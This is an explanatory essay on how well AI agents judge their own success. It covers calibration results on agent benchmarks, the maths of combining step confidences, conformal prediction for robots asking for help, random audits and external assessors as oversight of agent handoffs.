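*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 judged their own success. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are also the newest models in any study discussed here. The agents worked on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times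 and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each attempt.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. On τ-bench, all the agents remained severely overconfident, though the newer Claude models improved modestly.

Agents have improved less at assigning higher confidence to tasks they complete than to tasks they fail. On GAIA, this ability stagnated, and some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. Their average confidence now roughly matches how often they succeed, but it is no better at identifying which tasks they will fail.

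The τ-bench findings are harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination generally improved, but that most models' selective-prediction curves, a version of the risk-coverage curve, were indistinguishable from random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to choose which cases to keep. Both findings can be true if discrimination scores started at chance and have improved only slightly. Small improvements are also hard to measure with 26 tasks, and repeating each task five times doesn't make the tasks more varied.

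Mistakes in a benchmark can also make agents look overconfident. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. An agent that solves such a task correctly gets marked as a confident failure. Removing these tasks markedly improved calibration. Some of the overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro could have the same cause, but this would explain GPT-5.2-Codex's whole 38-point gap only if 38 of its 65 failed patches were correct, which seems unlikely.

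### Question answering compared with software work

Both Kaddour et al. and Rabanser et al. tested Claude Opus 4.5, with very different results. On GAIA, it was well calibrated and particularly good at identifying its weaker answers. On SWE-bench Pro, its estimates after an ordinary review were 34 points too high on average, with an AUROC of 0.55. GPT-5.2 also ranked its GAIA answers well, while the related GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of only 0.58 on its patches. This is fairly good evidence that a model's confidence can be useful for answering questions but nearly useless for judging code, although the prompts and surrounding software also differed.

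Part of the difference may come from how varied the tasks are. GAIA ranges from simple lookups to problems that take many steps, so an agent can rank its answers reasonably well just by recognising which questions are easy. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, and its confidence depends only on whether a task is easy or hard. With equal numbers of each, its AUROC is 0.81. On a benchmark with only the hard tasks, the same agent's AUROC is 0.5. SWE-bench Pro consists of demanding tasks, so results on it may understate how well an agent could predict its own success in a company where trivial and difficult bugs arrive together.

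Patches that passed the filters Cambronero and colleagues tested at Google were much more likely to be good, so the scores behind those filters carried some information. Those scores came from word probabilities, whereas the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study stated a percentage, so how confidence is measured may also matter.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) similarly finds that uncertainty scores from neural networks that analyse source code can be useful for ranking cases even when they are unsafe to read as probabilities. No score was consistently reliable across tasks and models. The paper attributes the errors partly to the models missing connections between distant parts of a program. A missed connection of this kind would also explain why the patch to the library catalogue looked right to a reviewer who hadn't checked the later function.

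Confidence is not always useful in question answering either. Before calibration training, Xuan and colleagues' search agents had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.67 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, about the same as the coding agents. On a separate set of short factual questions, the same agents reached 0.70 to 0.87. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied questions that require long web searches and found that confidence predicted success poorly early in the search and much better near the end. Halfway through, average confidence was 77 percent and the success rate was 31 percent, a gap as large as those for finished patches.

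## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole task

Small errors in an agent's confidence about each step become large errors about the whole task, and even perfectly calibrated step confidence doesn't determine how likely the task is to succeed. A designer might still ask about one step at a time, because agents judge whole tasks poorly and a single action, such as opening a file or running a query, is easier to judge. A handoff rule could then stop the agent at the first doubtful step.

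### Twenty steps

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability 0.98, the task succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. At 0.95 per step, that falls to about 36 percent. An agent that reports 0.98 when the true probability is 0.95 overestimates each step by 3 percentage points and the whole task by about 31.

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 would look excellent in a test of single steps. Yet a rule that hands over any step with confidence below 0.95 never stops this agent, so it lets through a task that fails almost two times in three. The rule wouldn't stop the agent even if the agent reported the true figure of 0.95 at every step.

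A stricter threshold is hard to set because it depends on the number of steps in the task, which the designer often doesn't know. For a 20-step task to have a 75 percent chance of success, each step needs a 0.986 probability of success, and for a 100-step task each needs 0.997. Precision also matters more when the probabilities are this high. Lowering the probability of every step in the 20-step task by one percentage point cuts its chance of success from 75 to 61 percent.

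### Steps that succeed or fail together

The calculation also assumed that the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues describe a two-step task where they are not, because one fair coin decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. With these same step confidences, the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

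For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With more steps, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine the answer. An exact product exists for any number of steps, but it uses conditional probabilities:

P(task succeeds) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × … × P(last step succeeds, given that all earlier ones did).

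Suppose an agent misreads 5 percent of its requests. When it misreads a request, it gets all 20 steps of the task wrong, and otherwise it gets them all right. Each step then succeeds 95 percent of the time, and multiplying the 20 rates together gives 36 percent. But the whole task succeeds 95 percent of the time, because if the first step succeeds, all the others do too.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers three other ways to combine step confidences: taking the last step's confidence, the lowest of any step, or the average. If every step has a confidence of 0.95, all three give 0.95 for the task. That is right for the agent that sometimes misreads requests, but 59 percentage points too high for the agent whose steps succeed or fail independently.

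Multiplying a model's confidence in each step gives too low an estimate of success on the whole task when errors are positively correlated, and too high an estimate when the model is overconfident about the steps. Lin and colleagues measured both effects on chains of four unrelated questions. Expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains when the step confidences were multiplied. In the only condition with a detectable correlation between errors, overconfidence shifted the estimate by 0.468, while correlation shifted it by only 0.048.

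The correlation mattered more when later steps depended on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with at most 50 steps per task. They counted a step as wrong if it moved the agent farther from the goal. Over 20 steps, multiplying the steps' actual success rates predicted that 49 percent of runs would have no wrong steps, but the true figure was 62 percent.

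### When the agent can retry

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that one failed step ruins the task. Many agents can repeat a failed query or undo an edit, which raises the chance of success. Suppose the agent with 20 independent steps and a success rate of 0.95 per step notices 80 percent of its failures and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the task succeeds 79 percent of the time instead of 36 percent.

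But retrying takes time. In ALFWorld, after their first wrong step, Qwen and a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, got back to where they had been in about 60 percent of cases. Yet Qwen completed only 10 percent of the tasks in which it had made such an error, compared with 51 percent of all tasks, and Llama completed 8 percent, compared with 32 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error. Harder tasks probably also cause more errors, so the error may explain only part of the difference. A threshold on step confidence would often have missed these errors, because the models' average confidence in the first wrong step was about 0.85.

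Even with retries, multiplying the success probabilities of the steps can give the exact probability of completing the task, if a step counts as successful whenever the task can still be completed afterwards. But nobody can tell whether it can from the step alone. They would have to estimate the whole task's chance of success, which the step confidences were supposed to replace.

### Estimates at checkpoints

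The alternative is to estimate, at several points during the run, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose evaluating these estimates with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (ECE), where a trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. An analyst pairs the estimate at each checkpoint with the final outcome of that run, then computes ECE over all the pairs. The analyst does not have to judge whether any single step was right, so the measure also works for agents that retry.

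Pooling early and late checkpoints can hide errors in an agent's estimates. Suppose an agent always estimates a 70 percent chance of success, but its runs go on to succeed after 90 percent of early checkpoints and 50 percent of late ones, because the easy tasks have finished by then. With equal numbers of early and late checkpoints, the pooled error is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also subtract the success rate from the average estimate separately for early and late steps, and a positive difference means the agent is overconfident.

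| Model and task | Pooled error | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions, up to 6 steps | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same questions | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks, up to 50 steps | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks, up to 50 steps | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were very overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. Recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B's estimates with a single curve for all steps cut the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence almost unchanged. A designer who looked only at the pooled error would think the problem was solved.

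The gaps late in a run arise partly because most runs still going by then will fail. An agent's confidence would therefore have to fall over time to stay accurate. Confidence did fall in the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied, but Llama's figures imply that its average confidence rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten.

Lin and colleagues also compared the estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. On the household tasks, the baseline ranked checkpoints much better. Its AUROC was 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen's estimates, and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama's. An AUROC of 0.29 is well below chance, so higher estimates from Llama tended to go with failure. On the short question-answering runs, the step number carried little or no information. Gemini's estimates ranked checkpoints better than the baseline did, while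 Qwen2.5-32B's advantage was too small to be reliable.

The household result, like Matsnev's test with random confidence scores, shows that the length of a run can account for much of the apparent ability to predict its outcome. A handoff rule could use the number of steps so far, which is known while the agent is working. But this would amount to a time limit, and it couldn't distinguish between two tasks that have both reached step 30. The evidence on long tasks also comes only from the two small models.

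### Before an irreversible step

An accurate estimate of success helps little if the agent makes it after the damage is done. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database in 20 steps, and step 15 deletes the old copy. If the transfer was faulty, repairing the records after the deletion takes 25 hours. Just before the deletion, the agent estimates its chance of success at 0.9. Continuing would lead to 2.5 hours of repair work on average, while a review takes 15 minutes, so the agent should hand over. After the deletion, the estimate may still be 0.9, but a handoff helps much less because a reviewer can no longer restore the records from the old copy.

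Lin and colleagues therefore argue that a handoff rule should compare the expected results of intervening now and of continuing. Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still require different decisions, for example if one agent is about to open the wrong file and the other is about to email the wrong person. Waiting can improve the estimate, since the agent learns more as it works, but the human can do less after each irreversible step. In the database example, the best time to ask the human is just before step 15, when the agent has done most of the work and the old copy still exists.

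Unfortunately, confidence may still be a poor predictor of success at that point. *Last Step Matters* tested five measures of uncertainty on 15 combinations of models and benchmarks. Halfway through the runs, none had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the runs were 90 percent complete. The best measure, the confidence the model stated in words, reached 0.85 only once the run was complete. Combining the five measures didn't help.

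### Learning an estimate from the trajectory

A separate model can learn from an agent's past runs to estimate the probability that a run succeeds. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features from the probabilities of the tokens the agent generated during a run. The features describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level in the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns them into a probability of success. The researchers chose a simple model because each benchmark supplied at most 500 runs, and larger neural networks gave less stable results with so few examples.

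Zhang and colleagues tested the method on runs it had not been trained on. The comparison below is with the confidence the agent stated in words.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, learned | AUROC, stated | AUROC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

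The method improved both calibration and ranking, but on HLE the improvement was almost entirely in calibration. The agent's overconfidence on HLE implies that it answered at most about a third of the questions correctly, so lowering every score would have removed most of the error. Temperature scaling of token probabilities still left an ECE of more than 0.43. This comparison makes the learned method look better than it should, because with two outcomes temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison because it can.

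Zhang and colleagues also trained the method on some benchmarks and tested it on others. The figures in brackets are for a version trained on the test benchmark itself.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.028 (0.055) | 0.689 (0.665) |
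| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |
| All seven other benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 (0.142) | 0.647 (0.686) |

Transfer worked well between similar kinds of question. From MMLU-Pro to HLE, the ranking stayed intact but the calibration became very poor, so a designer could keep the learned model and recalibrate it with some outcomes from the new task. From SimpleQA to GPQA, the ranking also got worse, which recalibration can't fix. The GAIA result is encouraging because those tasks require planning and several tools, but an AUROC of 0.647 is modest.

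This method needs the complete trajectory, and Zhang and colleagues only suggest adapting it to unfinished runs. It can therefore flag a result for a human to check, but it can't stop the agent before it deletes something. *Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closer to doing that by training a predictor on runs cut off at random points. It ends a run early if the predicted chance of success rises above 0.9 or falls below 0.1. On two tool-use benchmarks, this ended 45 and 37 percent of runs early, and the predictions for those runs were right 84 and 90 percent of the time. A calibrated predictor would be right more than 90 percent of the time at these thresholds, so this one was somewhat overconfident on at least the first benchmark.

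How a designer defines failure affects how early such a predictor can warn. *PrefixGuard* (2026) estimates the risk that a run will end in failure within a chosen number of steps, called the horizon. With a short horizon, training labels an early point in a failing run as safe, even if the decisive mistake has already happened. For a handoff before an irreversible step, the horizon should therefore extend to the end of the run. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) first estimates the chance of failure at each turn, then applies a separate rule that balances the accuracy of an alert against how early it comes.

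A predictor may also need rechecking whenever the agent changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that whether calibration carries over depends on the new agent system, even on the same benchmark.

As with the varied GAIA questions, a predictor can reach a high AUROC just by recognising which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached 0.94 on telecom customer-service tasks using full trajectories, and examines how much of such a score remains when comparing successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. A predictor that only recognises hard tasks is still useful for handoffs, because it can send those tasks to a human before the agent starts. But it can't detect when an agent has gone wrong on a task the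 agent usually completes, so it gives no reason to interrupt that run before an irreversible step.

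## Which repairs remove which errors

A model's confidence scores can be too high or too low, can fail to rank likely correct answers above likely errors, or can be reliable in both respects on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Repairing one of these errors often leaves the others in place.

| Error | Possible repairs | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong level | Recalibrate the score or move the threshold | Past outcomes at each score |
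| Wrong ranking | Add information about the case, or use a different model or assessor | A signal that differs between successes and failures |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Update the threshold from new outcomes, or hand over certain actions whatever the score | Outcomes for confident cases, or a list of costly actions |

Temperature scaling mainly changes the level of confidence, whereas training with a calibration reward can also improve the ranking. Changing the form of the output may help too. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained two versions of a model to interpret medical images. One wrote its answer as text, and the other gave a probability to each option on a list. Scoring the options cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten and left accuracy about the same, except that the text version was better at counting cells. The option-scoring version also had an extra trained component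 and learned more from each image, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement.

### The Confidence Gate Theorem

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if, and only if, the scores contain no inversion zone. An inversion zone is a range of scores whose cases have a higher average accuracy than all the cases above that range combined.

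The proof starts from the fact that raising the threshold from a to b removes the cases between them. Overall accuracy before the change is a weighted average of accuracy on the removed cases and on the remaining ones, so raising the threshold increases accuracy if the removed cases were less accurate than the rest and lowers it if they were more accurate. The condition is therefore close to a restatement of the conclusion, and Doku calls it straightforward. Designers can't use it to predict whether a new system will benefit from handoffs, but they can use it to decide what to look for in past outcomes.

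A system can pass this test and still have a poor handoff rule. In the earlier example, patches with confidence 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 were correct 80, 60 and 97 percent of the time. If half of all patches have a confidence of 0.95 and a quarter have each of the other two scores, merging everything gives an accuracy of 83.5 percent, merging the upper two groups gives 84.7 percent, and merging only the top group gives 97 percent. Accuracy rises at every step, so there is no inversion zone. But if a patch should be merged only when it has at least a 75 percent chance of being correct, no single cutoff gives the right decision for all three groups.

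Doku's experiments are more informative than the theorem. One experiment used 100,000 film ratings and a model that predicted how people would rate films. Confidence depended on how many past ratings the model had for the film or the person. Doku removed the least confident predictions and measured the error of the rest, so lower numbers are better.

| Share of predictions removed | New users, confidence from counts | Later ratings, confidence from counts | Later ratings, confidence from agreement of five models |
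|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Counts worked well for new users, where the main problem was missing data. They failed when the model had learned from early ratings and had to predict later ones. Doku's explanation is that a count measures how much data the model has, not whether a person's taste has since changed. Re-estimating the thresholds from recent ratings didn't help. After 15 percent of predictions were removed, the average error was 1.032 with the updated thresholds and 1.028 with the fixed ones. Agreement among five separately trained models provided different information and produced a much better ranking.

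Removing predictions at random changed the error by at most 0.003, so the table probably shows real effects. But the evidence that using counts fails under drift comes mainly from this one dataset, and Doku tested no live system. The results also cast doubt on one of the paper's suggested checks, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was 0.043 for the later ratings, where removing predictions backfired, and only 0.015 for new films, where removing them worked almost perfectly, so plotting accuracy against the threshold is safer.

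Some ranking errors can be fixed just by using existing information better. In advertising data, browsing sessions that a hand-tuned score rated low-confidence led to purchases or other conversions more often than those it rated medium-confidence (9.3 percent against 6.9 percent). A simple model fitted to the same features put the groups in the right order.

A system may handle few cases itself even when its confidence ranks them well. When Doku's method assigned 10,000 hospital patients to care pathways, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, from 23 percent in the lowest range to 94 percent in the highest. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the system handled only 3 percent of the patients and assigned 93 percent of those correctly.

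### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, sized to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a human for help.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability.

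KnowNo needs a cutoff for these probabilities, which it takes from calibration cases where the right option is known. Each case gets a nonconformity score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The score is high when the model doubted the right answer. With n calibration cases and a target error rate of ε, the cutoff is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

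With 100 cases and a 10 percent target, the cutoff is the 91st smallest score, because 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It might give the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. Two options remain, so it asks which one the person meant. If there were only one bowl and the robot gave it 0.9, it would act without asking.

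*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method works. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering the cases doesn't change their joint probability, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It falls among the lowest 91 with probability 91/101, or 90.1 percent. Using the 90th score would give 89.1 percent, just short of the target.

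This argument doesn't assume the model's probabilities are accurate. If they are poor, the right options get low probabilities in the calibration cases, so the cutoff becomes more lenient and the robot has more options left to ask about.

When a task has several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration task by the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. Because each task supplies only one score, its steps can depend on each other, and the guarantee applies to the whole task. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also calibrates on whole tasks, but chooses its threshold by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed.

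### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food in several steps or handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options, from the most probable down, until their total probability reaches a threshold. They tuned the threshold so both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
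|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for the plan and asked for help less often than the simpler rule, but still asked during most tasks. In the kitchen, the robot planned more tasks correctly than it completed, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can execute the actions and that the language model receives an accurate text description of the scene.

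KnowNo also replaced its language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The plan was still right 87 percent of the time, but requests for help rose from 67 to 86 percent. Conformal prediction compensated for the poor scores by asking for help more often, but it did not make the scores better at separating easy cases from hard ones. *CoFineLLM* (2025) addresses this problem by fine-tuning the planner so that fewer options remain, while keeping KnowNo's idea of calibrating on the worst step of each task.

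### What the guarantee leaves out

A robot with a 90 percent guarantee can be right less than 90 percent of the time when it acts alone. Suppose it acts alone on 50 of 100 tasks and asks about the other 50. The guarantee allows the right option to be missing from 10 of the 100 sets. If all 10 are for tasks the robot does alone, it is right on only 40 of those 50, or 80 percent. A designer who cares about unsupervised errors has to measure them separately.

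Average coverage, the share of sets that contain the right option, can also hide groups of cases where coverage is much lower. If 80 percent of kitchens have a familiar layout, and coverage is 95 percent in those and 70 percent in the rest, the average is still 90 percent. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as measures of uncertainty for an individual. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data. Some conformal methods guarantee it for groups chosen in advance, but they need more calibration cases.

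The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With any one set of 100 cases, coverage on new tasks will typically differ from 90 percent by about 3 points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cutoff so the target would hold for 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

Finally, the human has to choose the right option if it is in the set and stop the robot if it is not. If the person sees two wrong options and picks one of them, the robot makes an error even though it asked for help.

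### When conditions change after calibration

When new cases differ from the calibration cases, the cutoff may be too strict or too loose. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on predicting the cost and carbon use of AI agents, calibrated a conformal bound on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The bound then covered 98.8 percent of cases instead of the intended 90 percent. In a handoff rule, this extra caution would waste reviewers' time. Updating the bound as outcomes arrived brought coverage back to 90.0 percent.

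Without new outcomes, a designer can only prepare for a limited amount of change. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves that coverage falls by no more than an amount that depends on how far the new cases have moved from the calibration cases. Robust conformal prediction, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies to planning, widens its sets enough to keep the guarantee for every change up to a size the designer must choose in advance. If that size is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, a robot that followed KnowNo's rule would ask for help more often than necessary.

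In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) updated a robot's estimate of its uncertainty while it worked. The robot predicts its next movement with a margin around it and asks for help when the margin is too wide. Whenever it learns what the human would have done, it widens the margin if the human's movement fell outside it and narrows it slightly if not.

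In simulation, the method adapted well to a change in what the human wanted but had no clear advantage when the environment changed. In one task, the robot had learned to put a cup in one place, and the human then wanted it somewhere else. With this method, the human's share of the work rose at once from about 20 to 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for a method based on disagreement among several models, and the robot learned the new behaviour faster. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead, the two methods performed about equally. The method's guarantee concerns the long-run average, whereas each simulated task lasted at most 100 steps.

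The robot could detect the change because the human stepped in about 20 percent of the time even when the robot hadn't asked for help. Many handoff systems don't have this source of information.

### Errors that nobody sees

If people review only the cases a system hands over, nobody finds out whether the system was right when it was confident. The designer can check calibration only below the confidence threshold, because above it the system acts alone.

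*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a system can get stuck. Suppose the system should act only on answers with at least a 90 percent chance of being right, and its answers at a certain confidence are right 80 percent of the time. It starts by handing over 10 of these answers, and all 10 turn out to be right, which happens about 11 percent of the time. The system now estimates a success rate of 100 percent and stops handing over these answers, so it never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate.

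Their repair is to use a cautious lower bound for the success rate instead of the observed average. With a threshold of 0.9 and 50,000 queries, their formula would require 126 right answers in a row before the system acted alone, if we ignore the time that cases spend waiting for review. This protects against early luck but not against later changes, because the analysis assumes that the success rate stays constant, and the system gets no more outcomes from a group of cases once it stops handing them over.

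### Random audits

Checking a random sample of the confident cases provides the missing outcomes needed to estimate their error rate. If 5 percent of these cases were wrong, the chance of finding no error in 59 independent checks would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. A designer who finds no error in 59 cases can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 percent. If the sample contains one error, the designer would need 93 cases with at most that one error to reach the same conclusion.

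Stricter thresholds require far more checks. For payment software with a threshold of 0.99, the designer would want evidence that fewer than 1 percent of the merged patches are wrong, which takes 299 checks without an error. At 15 minutes each, this is about 75 hours, compared with 15 hours for the 59 checks. Both figures are for all the confident cases together, so the designer needs a separate sample to check the calibration curve just above the threshold.

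The calculation assumes independent cases and stable conditions. A sample of 59 cases from ordinary days would not reveal the errors on a day when a software update makes most decisions wrong, so audits have to continue for as long as the system runs. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies this to fraud detection by letting the system decide a group of cases alone only while completed random audits support doing so. Analysts handle the rest.

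A designer may want to check some cases more often than others, for example because their errors do more harm. This distorts the raw error rate, as *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) points out, but the designer can correct it if they know each case's chance of being checked. Suppose a company merges 100 payment patches and 900 others without review. It then audits half of the payment patches and finds 5 errors in 50, and audits 5 percent of the others and finds 1 error in 45. The raw error rate is 6 in 95, or 6.3 percent. But each payment error found stands for 2, and the other error stands for 20, so the estimate is 30 errors in 1,000 patches, or 3 percent. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for screening content, uses the same weighting to estimate how many bad items pass without review.

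### Letting audits set the threshold

Audit results can also move the threshold automatically. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, aim to keep the share of all errors that escape review close to a target, α. An expert reviews every decision below the threshold and a random fraction, γ, of those above it. A correct decision leaves the threshold where it is. An error found above the threshold raises it by

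η × (1 − γ − α)/γ,

and an error found below it lowers it by η × α, where η sets the size of the steps.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, an error above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.17, and an error below it lowers the threshold by 0.001. The upward step is so large because the expert checks only one in 20 confident decisions, so each error found there represents about 20 errors.

This method needs no assumptions about the confidence scores or about how conditions change. After n errors, the share that escaped review differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n on average. With the numbers above, this is 120/n, so guaranteeing a share between 8 and 12 percent takes 6,000 errors. A system that is wrong 5 percent of the time would make that many in 120,000 decisions. In experiments, the method usually came much closer to its target than this bound, but a company whose agent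 makes few decisions can't rely on the guarantee.

If successes and failures have the same confidence scores, the method can't do much better than random review, which has to cover 90 percent of decisions to catch 90 percent of errors. The method also reacts late when conditions change and confident decisions start to fail, because an average of 19 errors pass before the random checks find one.

### Triggers that ignore confidence

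A fixed rule can require a handoff to a human for actions such as deleting records, sending money or publishing a file, however confident the agent is. Overconfidence therefore can't prevent the handoff, and the rule still works on unfamiliar inputs as long as the action is recognisable.

Whether reviewing every deletion is worthwhile depends on how often the agent's confidence is wrong. Suppose a faulty deletion takes 25 hours to repair, a review takes 15 minutes, and the agent gives every deletion a confidence of 0.995. If that confidence is accurate, the expected repair time is 7.5 minutes, so a review wastes 7.5 minutes. If the true chance of success is 0.95, the expected repair time is 75 minutes, so a review saves 60. Reviewing every deletion therefore saves time overall if more than about one in nine has the lower chance of success, even if the designer doesn't know which ones.

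A list of risky actions covers only the dangers its author thought of. A rule that catches every delete command would miss an agent that overwrites the same records with an empty file. In Liu and Du's sales assistant, the confidence rule caught most of the risky cases that the fixed pricing rules missed. Using fixed rules and a confidence rule together catches more errors than using either alone, but also causes more handoffs.

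The check also has to run outside the agent. If the agent decides whether an action is irreversible, it can misunderstand the action and fail to trigger the rule. Ordinary code that inspects each command before it runs avoids this problem, but it may not flag a harmless-looking command that has permanent effects in another system.

### Separate assessors

The confidence score can come from a different model. In one of Gibbs and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 judged eight times whether another model's response to a dangerous request was safe, and the share of "safe" votes was the confidence score. Across 7,040 responses, the score averaged 0.83 for responses that people considered safe and 0.05 for those they considered unsafe. The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were far worse at separating good patches from bad ones, but recognising a refusal is probably much easier than recognising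 a faulty patch.

An assessor that gains nothing from approval has no incentive to inflate its score, but it may still share the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks. An assessor that catches 80 percent of failures, whatever their cause, lets 4 through. But if the agent failed 10 of the 20 because it misread the request, and the assessor misreads it the same way, the assessor catches none of those 10. It still catches 8 of the other 10, so 12 get through.

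Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, most of the predictions that the three models shared were wrong. Telling a model to look for bugs lowered its estimates without reliably improving the ranking. An assessor is more likely to help if it has information the agent lacked, such as the results of tests the agent never ran. Designers should also test the assessor on the agent's own failures, including those found by random audits, because a high score on unrelated errors is weak evidence that it can catch errors it shares with the agent.

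### Reviewers who see the agent's confidence

Audits and handoffs depend on the human's judgment, which the agent's confidence can influence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system that showed its confidence. Well-calibrated confidence improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20 percent (95 percent interval 18 to 23). Miscalibrated confidence improved it by only 2 percent, and the interval included zero. Participants were more likely to accept advice given with high confidence, even when it was wrong. They also tended to reject correct advice when it came with miscalibrated low confidence.

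Professional reviewers may behave differently from people solving puzzles, especially if they can run tests or look up records. But the result suggests that an agent's wrong confidence score can mislead a reviewer who sees it. A developer who sees a confidence of 0.97 on a faulty patch may check it less carefully and approve it.

This would also weaken the audits, because they sample the cases with high scores. If auditors miss 30 percent of the errors they review, 59 checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is below about 7 percent, not 5. Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that the expert is always right. Auditors should therefore record their own judgment before they see the agent's score. Showing the score may help reviewers on cases that the system hands over, if recent audits have found it well calibrated.
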